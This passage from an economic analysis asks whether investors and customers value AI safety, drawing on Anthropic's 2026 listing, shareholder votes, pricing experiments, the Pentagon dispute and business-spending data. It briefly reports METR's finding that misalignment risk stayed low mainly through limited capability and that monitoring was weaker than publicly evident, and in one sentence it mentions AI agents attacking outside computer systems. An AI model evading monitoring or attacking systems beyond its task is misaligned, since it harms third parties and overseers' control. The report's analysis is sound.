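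By 2 December Anthropic's market value had passed $2 trillion, a level the offer had not reached. The founders' control, the Trust and the warnings about extinction had not changed since November, so they cannot explain why the share price rose 62% from its low to the close on 3 December. They may have limited the rise, but changes in investors' mood and in expectations about Anthropic's next models fit its timing better.

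### The comparison with SpaceX

SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. It raised $75 billion at first, and $86.2 billion in total after its banks used their option to buy more shares. Anthropic raised more money at a lower valuation, so either listing could be called the largest in history, depending on the measure.

In May, the comptrollers of New York City and New York State and the head of CalPERS, California's public pension fund, wrote to SpaceX to object to its reported governance plans. They called the structure the most favourable to management ever brought to US public markets at such a scale, according to the NYC Comptroller (2026). Together the three managed more than $1 trillion. SpaceX still completed its listing in June.

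The objections concerned shareholders' rights, not AI safety. SpaceX's success suggests that investors will buy shares in a company whose governance favours its management even if it has no trust or public benefit purpose like Anthropic's. Their acceptance of founder control at Anthropic is therefore poor evidence that they valued its mission. In both cases, they may have accepted it because they wanted shares in a fast-growing company and could not get them on better terms.

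The difference in valuation does not show that investors penalised Anthropic for caution either. xAI has a much weaker safety framework, but it is only one part of SpaceX. Anthropic and SpaceX also listed five months apart, and AI shares had fallen heavily in October.

### Outside checks on Anthropic's safety claims

The law protects investors against false statements in a prospectus, but the cover page must state that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has judged the document's accuracy or adequacy. METR was a better source for investors who wanted an expert opinion on Anthropic's safety. It published a review of part of the company's risk report on 20 October, six days before the prospectus.

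In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also came to think, based on material that Anthropic withheld from the public version, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

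This matters to investors because METR's reason for considering the risk low weakens with each better model. If Anthropic succeeds commercially by making its models more capable, it will have to rely increasingly on the safeguards that METR found less convincing. METR's access also shows the limits of public disclosure, since a buyer who read only the public report would have thought too highly of the monitoring.

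It is unclear whether investors took any notice. The three who spoke to Forlini attributed the valuation to pricing strategy, spending, growth and politics, but three people cannot represent all the buyers. There was no share price in October to react. Days before trading began, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. If this criticism deterred any investors, they were too few to stop the offer price from rising above its original range.

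### A delay eleven days after the listing

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company would use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

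A delay hurts the company, and outsiders can eventually see whether it happened, so it is a more credible signal than a warning in a prospectus. It also went further than Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus would have led investors to expect, since he took it to mean that Anthropic would slow down only alongside its rivals. Investors who had bought at $83 could still sell their shares, though it was too late for them to negotiate.

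The shares rose about 7% at the opening and almost 16% by the close. The rumours about encryption and a recovery in technology shares make it impossible to credit the delay with any of this. A rough calculation shows how small its effect could have been. If the delay pushed all of Anthropic's future cash back by six weeks, and investors required a yearly return of 15%, the company would lose a fraction of its value equal to

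1 − 1.15^(−6/52) ≈ 1.6%

At the previous closing price, that was about $26 billion. The true cost could be smaller, because existing models keep earning money during the delay, or larger if customers moved to a rival with a better model. Investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster, but the price cannot show whether they liked it, disliked it slightly or ignored it.

The listing also made delays easier to afford. Sharma suggests that boards ask what a 90-day delay would do to a company's finances. A quarter without any revenue would have cost Anthropic about $17 billion, equal to 7% of the cash it had after the sale. Its main constraint is now more likely to be competition than a shortage of money.

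### How to interpret the price

Investors may have accepted Anthropic's mission as part of what they were buying. The company had told them it might withhold a model, and they still paid more than it had first asked. Some may have seen caution as good for business, as Greenoaks did in the May round. On this interpretation, a developer can put safety ahead of short-term profit and still raise more in a public offering than any company before it.

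Investors may equally have ignored the mission because they did not expect it to bind anyone. The founders hold most of the votes, the company can rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy, and few outsiders could sue to enforce the Trust's rights. Investors who saw a 5% chance that the mission would one day cost them 20% of the company's value would have marked the shares down by only 1%, or 83 cents at the offer price. The analyst Dan Ives predicted that the shares would reach $120 by the end of the year, citing revenue growth and the value of intelligence.

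An investor could also have believed the warning about extinction and still paid the full price. Extinction would make every company's shares worthless, so investors can't avoid the risk by buying shares in another company. They have reason to pay less for Anthropic's shares in particular only because of harms that would affect it more than other companies, such as lawsuits, lost customers or a government order to stop.

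Each of these beliefs is compatible with an offer at $83. To tell them apart, researchers would need the price of a similar laboratory that had no such mission and listed under similar conditions. SpaceX has too many other businesses for this comparison. OpenAI may list in 2027, but its structure is also meant to protect a public mission.

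## Surveys, experiments and shareholder votes

Share prices and funding terms reflect investors' views on safety, but also their views on growth, interest rates and much else. Researchers can isolate views on safety by asking people about it, or by changing only what a company discloses and observing the response. Shareholders, who have money in the company, also vote on one question at a time. But people commit almost no money by answering or voting, so the results may overstate what they would do with their own money.

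### Experiments with investors

*Fruitless effort?* (2025) reports two experiments on how nonprofessional investors react to a company's account of its risk management. In the first, participants read a specific account, a generic one or none. Those who read the specific account judged the company a better investment than those who read none, while the generic account made almost no difference. The second experiment indicated that the specific account's greater length did not fully explain its effect.

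The experiments were not about AI, but the result fits the theory of cheap talk, in which investors ignore statements that any company could make. A developer might therefore gain more from one measurable commitment than from several pages of general statements about "appropriate safeguards". However, small investors do not set the price in private funding rounds, and people who judge a company favourably may not invest in it.

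*How to Disclose?* (Wang, 2026) measured real payments on Kickstarter, a website where people pay in advance for products that creators hope to make. Kickstarter requires creators to disclose their use of AI. The study treated this rule as a natural experiment and found that it reduced the money raised by projects involving AI by 39.8% and their number of backers by 23.9%, which implies that the average payment per backer fell by about 21%.

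Projects that used more AI lost more, but losses were smaller when the creator's disclosure was explicit and seemed authentic. In additional randomised experiments, Wang traced the loss to doubts about the creator's competence and suspicions of AI washing.

Kickstarter's rule covers the use of AI rather than its safety, and Kickstarter backers are closer to customers than to shareholders. Investors in an AI laboratory already know that it uses AI, so they have no reason to impose the same penalty. The finding about wording is more likely to apply to these investors, because it agrees with the experiments on risk management.

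### What large investors say they look for

Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) cites a survey of 800 institutional investors, such as pension funds, that together manage over $17 trillion. Of these investors, 96% were investing in AI-related opportunities, and 63% expected AI to influence their investment decisions more than anything else over the next five years. These answers show investors' interest in AI, but not whether they examine a developer's safety before buying.

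Interviews at AI start-ups give a little evidence about earlier-stage investors. In *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one interviewee said that investors want "first and foremost" a company that can grow and eventually let them sell their stake. The interviews also mention institutional investors who wanted companies to be mindful of how they applied AI. The interviews took place before ChatGPT was released, and the interviewees were seeking investment rather than making it.

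Some investors have since helped to design questions about AI safety. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024) drew on workshops with investors to develop a way of assessing companies' AI risks. One of its questions is whether a company has a clear system for reporting serious AI incidents to outsiders, and the matching measure is the number of incidents it has reported. That number is easy to compare but hard to interpret, since a company that reports none may be careful or secretive.

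Norway's sovereign wealth fund has published broader expectations. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho, the chief executive and head of governance of the fund's manager, Norges Bank Investment Management, hold boards accountable for the responsible development and use of AI. They expect companies to be able to explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems, and want independent experts to verify and regularly audit both the systems and the companies' risk management. They also want additional controls on systems that could pose particularly severe risks. A safety framework could meet many of these expectations, although the fund does not ask for capability thresholds or a promise to pause.

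The fund also favours comprehensive AI regulation, partly because it owns shares across the whole economy. If one company's AI harms other businesses, the fund loses money on its shares in them. It therefore has a financial reason to care about some harms that the developer's other shareholders can ignore.

Other owners differ over which harms would lead them to act. Railpen, which manages pensions for British railway workers, will consider voting against a director if a company's AI has an "egregious social impact" and its governance is inadequate. San Francisco's public pension fund will generally vote on the basis of AI oversight only after poor oversight has materially harmed shareholders. A vote under that rule could discipline a company for a costly product failure, but it offers little protection against a catastrophe because it would come too late.

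Majority Action found that none of the 25 largest US asset managers or 25 largest US public pension funds explicitly mentioned AI in their voting policies. The group campaigns for investors to take AI risks more seriously, but anyone can check this finding against the policies. It says European policies are stronger, and attributes this partly to the EU's AI Act and to a broader view there of investors' legal duties.

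Companies have little reason to disclose AI risks unless large owners expect them to. *Unmitigated?* (2026) found that most of the world's largest companies do not publicly acknowledge any AI risks. It argues that companies that acknowledge them gain little credit and may even attract criticism, because disclosure is not yet normal. In the theory of silence as bad news, investors mark down a silent company only if they expect it to have information to disclose.

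### Shareholder votes on AI risk

A shareholder proposal usually asks a company to publish a report or change how its board works. The board almost always recommends voting against it, and even a majority vote is usually only advisory. The vote still shows how many investors will publicly disagree with management.

The table below combines results from Microsoft (2025), Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) and PRI, a network of investors. Glass Lewis advises shareholders on how to vote. The last column shows how Norway's fund voted, mostly from records that Norges Bank Investment Management publishes.

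| Company and year | Subject of proposal | Support | Estimate without founders' or insiders' special shares | Norway's fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2025 | Human rights checks on customers | 26.3% | – | Against |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Use of data in AI | 13.4% | – | – |
| Microsoft, 2025 | AI for oil and gas production | 8.8% | – | – |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Censorship by generative AI | 0.7% | – | – |
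| Alphabet, 2025 | Human rights effects of AI-driven advertising | 14.3% | – | – |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Use of data in AI | 12.2% | 37.6% | Against |
| Alphabet, 2026 | AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% | For |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Climate goals and AI's energy use | 7.3% | 22.6% | Against |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Customer data and privacy | 6.0% | 18.5% | For |
| Alphabet, 2026 | AI oversight by the audit committee | 3.7% | 11.5% | Against |
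| Meta, 2026 | Use of data in AI | 10.2% | at least 26% | Against |
| Meta, 2026 | Data centres and climate goals | 6.9% | at least 18% | Against |
| Amazon, 2026 | Data centres and climate goals | 18.4% | – | – |

No proposal in the table covers dangerous capabilities, the thresholds in a safety framework or the conditions for pausing development. Investors who voted for these proposals mostly expressed concern about privacy, misinformation, human rights or energy. The votes don't measure whether they also care about catastrophic risk.

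Support was higher in earlier years. A proposal on AI misinformation won 21% of the vote at Microsoft in December 2023, according to Fortune (2024). At Apple in February 2024, 37.5% of votes favoured a report on the company's use of AI. GeekWire reported that Microsoft's shareholders rejected three more proposals on AI risks in December 2024.

At Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, average support for AI proposals fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. But the proposals differ from year to year, and the 2026 fall was probably due more to new proposals than to investors changing their minds. From 2025 to 2026, support for the data proposal went from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet and from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta, according to Glass Lewis. Support for Amazon's climate proposal fell slightly more, from 20.1% to 18.4%. A new proposal on Alphabet's use of water for AI received 1.5%.

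Hong's wider review for the voting adviser ISS, *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025*, found that support for AI proposals, apart from the few about the environment, had fallen less than support for environmental and social proposals in general. Part of the decline at the largest companies may therefore reflect investors' growing reluctance to back such proposals on any subject.

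### The effect of founders' votes

Alphabet's founders and other insiders hold Class B shares with ten votes each. These make up 6.9% of the company's shares but carry 58.9% of its votes, so a proposal the holders oppose cannot pass. Anthropic's founders have a similar veto on general matters. Alphabet does not publish results by type of share, but outsiders can estimate how everyone else voted:

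s = F / (N − B)

F is the number of votes for the proposal, N is the total number of votes cast, including abstentions, and B is the number of votes attached to Class B shares. The formula assumes that every Class B share voted against. For the 2026 data proposal, F was 1.51 billion, N was 12.37 billion and B was 8.36 billion, which gives support of 37.6% among the other shareholders.

Equal voting rights would have produced a different result, because the founders would still own their shares. If each Class B share had carried one vote and opposed the proposal, support would have been about 31%. The founders' extra votes therefore lowered the percentage in favour considerably, but the proposal would have failed even without those extra votes.

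The table's estimates for Meta use the founder's 60.8% of all voting power. Support among other shareholders was probably higher than the minimum shown, because some of them did not vote, which made the founder's share of the votes cast larger. After these adjustments, support for the climate proposals looks similar at Alphabet, at Meta and at Amazon, where no founder controls the vote. By contrast, the data proposal won 37.6% support among Alphabet's other shareholders but only 13.4% at Microsoft, where founders' special shares cannot explain the low figure.

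Open MIC puts independent support for the Alphabet misinformation proposal, which it backed, at 28.9%, close to the 28.6% in the table. Majority Action counts 18 AI proposals across the US market in 2025, of which eight won more than 20% of independent votes and five won more than 30%. A substantial minority of outside investors will therefore back greater disclosure, although few companies have to provide it.

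### How Norway's fund used its votes

The fund's expectations did not lead Norges Bank Investment Management to support every AI proposal. It backed the reports on misinformation and customer data at Alphabet in 2026, as well as an assessment of data protection in Meta's chatbots. It opposed the other data proposals at both companies and the plan to make Alphabet's audit committee responsible for AI. At Microsoft in 2024, it likewise supported a report on misinformation and opposed one on where AI data came from.

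The fund says it opposes a proposal when the company appears to have no significant gaps in managing or reporting the risk. Alphabet had created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025, which gave shareholders a reason to reject a second arrangement for overseeing AI. Voting against the audit committee proposal was therefore consistent with the fund's view that boards are accountable for AI.

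The fund's votes on human rights also varied by company. It opposed the 2025 proposal at Microsoft, in which it held about $50 billion of shares, according to Skjeseth (2025). The next year it supported a human rights report at Meta. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2025* records that the fund voted with boards on 94% of resolutions in 2025, but Bloomberg reports that it supported 23% of sustainability-related shareholder proposals. The fund publishes its votes five days before each meeting, so they can influence how others vote.

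That influence has limits. More than 40 investors backed the Alphabet proposal on customer data, which concerned governments' possible misuse of Google's AI and cloud services. Nolan (2026) reports in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* that these investors managed $1.15 trillion but held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, or 0.05% of the company. Even with the Norwegian fund's support, the proposal won an estimated 18.5% of votes outside Class B.

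Some of these investors gave commercial reasons. Joshua Brockwell of Azzad Asset Management told Nolan that Alphabet might struggle to recruit because students had pledged not to work there. His argument resembles Amodei's claim that responsible practices helped Anthropic hire, although Brockwell was discussing human rights. Alphabet replied that its existing disclosures provided meaningful transparency.

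Microsoft's shareholders will vote again on human rights checks on 8 December 2026. The investors who filed the new proposal hold more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, compared with $80 million for the previous year's filers, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). The sponsors still own a tiny part of the company, so the result will depend on whether large funds change their votes.

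Shareholders may soon have fewer chances to vote on AI risks. Shareholder proposals to US companies on all subjects fell from 951 in 2025 to about 789 in 2026, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). SEC staff had largely stopped reviewing companies' requests to leave proposals off the ballot. Amazon sought to exclude seven proposals in 2026, and none reached a vote.

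The SEC has proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8, the federal rule that governs shareholder proposals (Mr. CorpGov, 2026, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*). Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' right to make proposals through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). If the rule is abolished, investors in companies that make no such promise might have to rely on private meetings or on voting against directors.

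### What customers say they would pay

Economists can estimate the value of a safeguard with a discrete choice experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between products with different features. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) uses this method to compare the ethical principles people want AI systems to follow. If price is one of the features, a simple model gives the value of a safeguard as

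W = β_s / β_p

β_s measures how much the safeguard increases a product's appeal, and β_p measures how much each extra dollar reduces it. If an independent safety audit adds 0.6 and each extra dollar a month subtracts 0.2, the audit is worth $3 a month. People would be equally likely to choose the audited product at $13 or an otherwise identical one at $10.

Such experiments make people give something up, which a survey question like "Is safety important to you?" does not. But they also show every participant the audit. A real customer might never notice it, so the $3 estimate could be too high even if everyone answered honestly.

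Another survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), asked what people would pay for AI agents to help with different parts of their lives. The median monthly amount ranged from $2 for mental health and emotional support to $8.99 for workplace and professional help. People who trusted AI more were more likely to offer a monthly payment. Each additional unit of trust multiplied the odds by 1.52, which would raise a 50% chance to about 60%.

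Among people willing to pay, trust did not clearly predict how much they would pay. A reputation for safety might therefore help a developer win customers without allowing it to charge more. But the survey measured trust in AI generally, not in one company's framework, and people may trust AI because they already find it useful.

### Bids for a safety label

In an experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), people could bid for a label guaranteeing that a personalised AI service would not leak their data. Their average bid was close to the most that a risk-neutral person should pay, according to economic theory. For example, if a leak had a 10% chance of happening and would cost someone $20, that maximum would be $2.

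People who chose the personalised service bid more for the label than it was worth to them in theory, although their choice suggested that they worried less about privacy. This is encouraging for companies that invest in data security. However, the label removed all risk of a leak, which few real certificates could guarantee. In the example, an audit that halved the risk would be worth only $1, or less to a buyer who doubted the auditor.

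Researchers can also design bids so that people have no reason to exaggerate. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI models. The researchers then selected one model at random. Only people who had bid at least the cost of providing that model could subscribe, and the price was that cost rather than their bid.

Suppose a subscription is worth £5 a week to someone. If the price is £4, a person who bids £5 buys it for £1 less than it is worth to them, while a person who bids £3 misses out. If the price is £6, a person who bids £7 has to pay more than it is worth to them. The best bid is always the true value, because the bid determines whether the person buys but not the price. A study of safety could use the same procedure with two versions of a model, one of which has been independently audited.

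Economists disagree about how much it matters whether participants in experiments pay real money. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) relies on stated values, arguing that experiments with and without real payments often give fairly similar results. It cites a 2005 review by Murphy and colleagues, which found a median ratio of hypothetical to real values of 1.35, though the ratio was much higher in some studies. At the median ratio, a customer who says a safeguard is worth $3 would pay about $2.20.

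The gap between what people say in surveys and what they buy may be wider for safety than for ordinary features. People can approve of a careful company in a survey without spending anything, and they may want to appear responsible. An employee who answers a survey about AI suppliers may also have no control over the budget, or may have to choose whichever model does the job best.

### Two meanings of "safety"

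Customers often consider an AI product safe if it keeps data private and doesn't make expensive mistakes, while developers writing safety frameworks are mainly concerned with severe harm to the public. "Security" in a framework largely means preventing the theft of model weights, but a business buyer may take it to mean protecting its customers' records.

What people will pay for a safety guarantee depends partly on how much of the harm would fall on them. A data leak harms the customer directly, so a guarantee against it has a clear private value. Suppose an AI model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a disaster that costs the world $1 trillion. The expected cost is $1 billion a year, and if the losses fell equally on 8 billion people, each customer's share would be about 12 cents.

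If the developer had 100 million paying customers, each would have to pay $10 a year to cover the expected cost. Few would pay that just to protect themselves, especially since one person's subscription barely changes the risk. Most would need to care about other people, or believe the same safeguards also made the product better for them.

A business that ranks safety first may choose the supplier with the best data protection, regardless of how that supplier tests for biological weapons risks. Surveys of buyers can distinguish the two concerns only if researchers name the harm, state who would suffer it and have buyers weigh the safeguard against price and performance.

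## What customers did

Changing supplier takes more effort than answering a survey, and sometimes money. Customers had a clear occasion to act on a developer's principles at the end of February 2026. Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that act without human control. The government cut the company off, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the next day.

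### The refusal and the penalty

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts how the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

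On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's executives until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If they refused, he said, the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to comply. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

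The formal designation arrived on 4 March and was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts and did not affect the vast majority of customers.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August the California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views on AI, and that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors' unrelated dealings with the company. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

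On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

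### Government and contractor business

The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists the damage that Anthropic's executives described in court declarations in March.

| Business affected | Executives' account |
|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million a year lost immediately |
| All public sector customers | More than $500 million a year expected in 2026, which could shrink or disappear |
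| A project for the Food and Drug Administration | A partner switched to a rival's model, ending more than $100 million of expected revenue |
| Financial institutions | Negotiations worth about $180 million disrupted |
| One further contract | $15 million paused |
| A financial technology company | Contract cut from $10 million to $5 million |

Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, estimated that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic was asking judges to intervene, so it had a reason to stress the harm, just as Amodei had a reason to reassure customers a few days earlier. The specific deals are firmer evidence, and they were small for a company of Anthropic's size. The $150 million was about 1% of its annualised revenue in February, and the four commercial items total about $300 million.

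Anthropic's annualised revenue still more than tripled between February and May. This is consistent with Rao's estimate, because revenue might have grown by a few billion more without the dispute. Rao also predicted that the government's actions would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. Any such effect was too small to stop the company from raising money in May at more than twice its February valuation.

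The Pentagon took months to replace Claude. It cancelled its contracts but required Anthropic to keep supplying the models for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers (Fortune, 2026). Officials had called Anthropic a security risk, but the California judge noted in August that the government was still discussing the use of Mythos, the company's newer and most capable model, in sensitive work.

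The commercial customers who held back seem to have feared the government's reaction, and had not necessarily formed any view of Anthropic's safety. The financial technology company blamed the "situation" with the Pentagon, and more than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what associating with it might mean for them. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could damage its reputation however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections.

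### Consumers and the two apps

Some social media users called for a boycott of ChatGPT over OpenAI's Pentagon deal, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) includes the app data company Sensor Tower's estimates of what people did. The table shows the estimated day-over-day changes in the United States.

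| Measure and date | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, Friday 27 February | +37% | +14% |
| Downloads, Saturday 28 February | +51% | −13% |
| Daily users, Friday | +12% | – |
| Daily users, Saturday | +5% | −13% |
| Daily users, Sunday 1 March | +8% | −5% |
| Revenue from in-app subscriptions, Friday | +28% | – |
| Revenue from in-app subscriptions, Saturday | +25% | – |
| Uninstalls, Saturday | – | +295% |

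Claude's downloads doubled in two days, and its in-app subscription revenue rose by 60%. The subscriptions matter most because people were paying for the product rather than just trying it. Claude reached the top of Apple's US App Store on Saturday, and on Monday it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

OpenAI's losses were smaller than the uninstall figure suggests. Uninstalls roughly quadrupled on Saturday, but Lee does not say how many people deleted the app, and deleting it does not cancel a subscription. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States were only 2% below the previous week's level, so most of the weekend fall was probably the usual drop when people stop work. Visits to its website were down 17% on Sunday, but Lee compared that Sunday with a Monday, so that fall is hard to interpret too.

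ChatGPT had about 60 times as many mobile users as Claude, so the same weekend could change Claude's user numbers substantially and barely affect ChatGPT's. Claude's US daily users rose by about 27% from Friday to Sunday. If the ratio was similar in the United States, that increase equalled less than half of 1% of ChatGPT's users there.

Claude had been climbing the App Store rankings before the dispute. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* reports that it ranked 42nd before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT, and stayed in the top ten afterwards. Lee gives a conflicting account, placing it more than 20 places below the top on 22 February. Anthropic had also recently made switching easier by letting people import another AI assistant's memory of them. Neither the advertisements nor the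 import feature explains why downloads jumped on the two days when the dispute dominated the news.

It is less certain whether people were rewarding Anthropic's principles. Many may just have heard of Claude for the first time. Downloads of Google's Gemini rose by 9% over the same two days, compared with a usual 2%, although Google had no part in the dispute. So some people probably wanted to leave ChatGPT without a strong preference for where to go.

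Lee's figures end on 3 March, when Claude was still first in the App Store and ChatGPT's uninstalls were still rising. Four days of data are too few to show whether the new subscribers stayed after their first month or whether the people who left ChatGPT came back.

### Business spending from 2025 to 2026

Data on business customers cover a much longer period. Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and pays invoices, reports each month what share of its US business customers paid each AI supplier. Its sample includes more than 85,000 businesses, and any payment during the month counts (Benaich 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). A business with one $20 subscription therefore counts as much as one that spends millions.

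The table starts with Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, which covers October 2025, and ends with *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Kharazian (2026), Ramp's lead economist. Some changes differ slightly from those calculated from the shares shown because of rounding.

| Month | Paid Anthropic | Change in points | Paid OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | +2.1 | 35.8% |
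| November 2025 | 15.1% | +0.8 | 34.8% |
| December 2025 | 16.7% | +1.6 | 36.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | +2.8 | 35.9% |
| February 2026 | 24.4% | +4.9 | about 35% |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | +6.3 | 35.2% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | +3.8 | 32.3% |
| September 2026 | 43.7% | – | 40.6% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | +1.1 | 40.6% |

Anthropic had its best month in March, just after the government blacklisted it. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* concludes that businesses "shrugged it off", but also mentions that a judge had temporarily blocked the blacklisting, which may have reassured some.

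The dispute did not start Anthropic's rise, however. Its monthly gain had already grown from 1.6 points in December to 4.9 in February, and only the last two days of February came after Trump's order. If the gain had kept growing at the same average pace, it would have been about 6.6 points in March, slightly more than the actual 6.3. This comparison is crude, since the gain could not keep growing at that pace for long. The refusal could also have attracted about as many customers as the designation frightened away.

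Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* suggests that Anthropic was winning customers partly because it had become "cool", and cites the backlash over OpenAI's Pentagon deal. The backlash is a poor explanation for the February figures in the same piece, because OpenAI announced the deal on the last day of that month.

OpenAI's share of businesses hardly changed in March but fell by 2.9 points in April. That could be a delayed response to the Pentagon deal, if companies waited until their subscriptions came up for renewal. OpenAI's growth picked up after the release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and by October the company had a larger share than before the dispute.

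Many businesses were adding a supplier rather than switching, so they had not rejected either Anthropic or OpenAI on principle. In January, 16% of businesses paid both companies, up from 8% a year earlier, according to Kharazian in *Anthropic's breakout month*. That 16% included about four in five of Anthropic's business customers. By October, the two companies' shares added up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have been paying both.

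Ramp's figures for the share of businesses using each AI company are also a poor guide to revenue. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. If Anthropic gained thousands of small customers, its share of businesses would rise even if a few banks and defence contractors cut their spending.

### Safety or coding

Anthropic told investors that its safety positioning may attract business customers. If that were the main reason for its growth, it should have done especially well with cautious buyers, and the March figures only partly fit that pattern. Anthropic led OpenAI by six percentage points in finance, where banks are heavily regulated, but its largest lead was nine points among software and other information businesses, the sector that writes the most software. It also led by three points in professional services, while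 OpenAI led in every other sector.

Spending by department also suggests that safety frameworks had little effect on what customers bought. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Engineers are likely to choose a model by how well it writes code, which most of them can judge without reading its developer's safety framework.

Growth also followed product improvements. Anthropic's largest monthly gain of 2025 up to October was 3.6 points in March, the month after it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the first version of its coding agent, Claude Code. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* links the growth in business adoption during 2025 to a large improvement in what models could do, and suggests that adoption stalled in November because the effect of that improvement had faded.

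Customers had reasons besides price and benchmark scores to choose Anthropic. In February, Ramp considered Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex roughly comparable, with Codex cheaper and arguably better on some benchmarks. Yet Anthropic was winning about 70% of first-time buyers who chose between the two companies. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April despite frequent outages, usage limits and higher costs. A reputation for safety may have contributed, but so may the habits of engineers who had used Claude first and recommended it to colleagues.

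SpaceXAI, the AI business that SpaceX acquired with xAI, is a useful comparison because xAI scored poorly for both its framework and its conduct. The share of Ramp's businesses paying SpaceXAI rose from under 2% in February to 6.3% in October, including a 2.2-point rise in one month, twice Anthropic's gain. Kharazian attributes this growth to a good coding product, a popular consumer agent and plentiful computing power. Fast growth is easier from a small share, but a weak safety record clearly did not prevent it.

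Customers also seem to have taken little notice of bad safety news about OpenAI. In October, the month after Amodei publicised the agents' attack on outside computer systems, OpenAI's share of businesses was unchanged. Business spending on its models grew by 2.1%, compared with 0.5% for Anthropic's models.

Price may matter more as AI use spreads beyond engineering teams, and Kharazian expects customer service teams to choose cheaper, faster models. The average price of processing a given amount of text fell by 21% in one month in the autumn. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* finds that many businesses are sensitive to cost, although cheap Chinese models had not visibly reduced the number of businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic.

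### What buyers require in contracts

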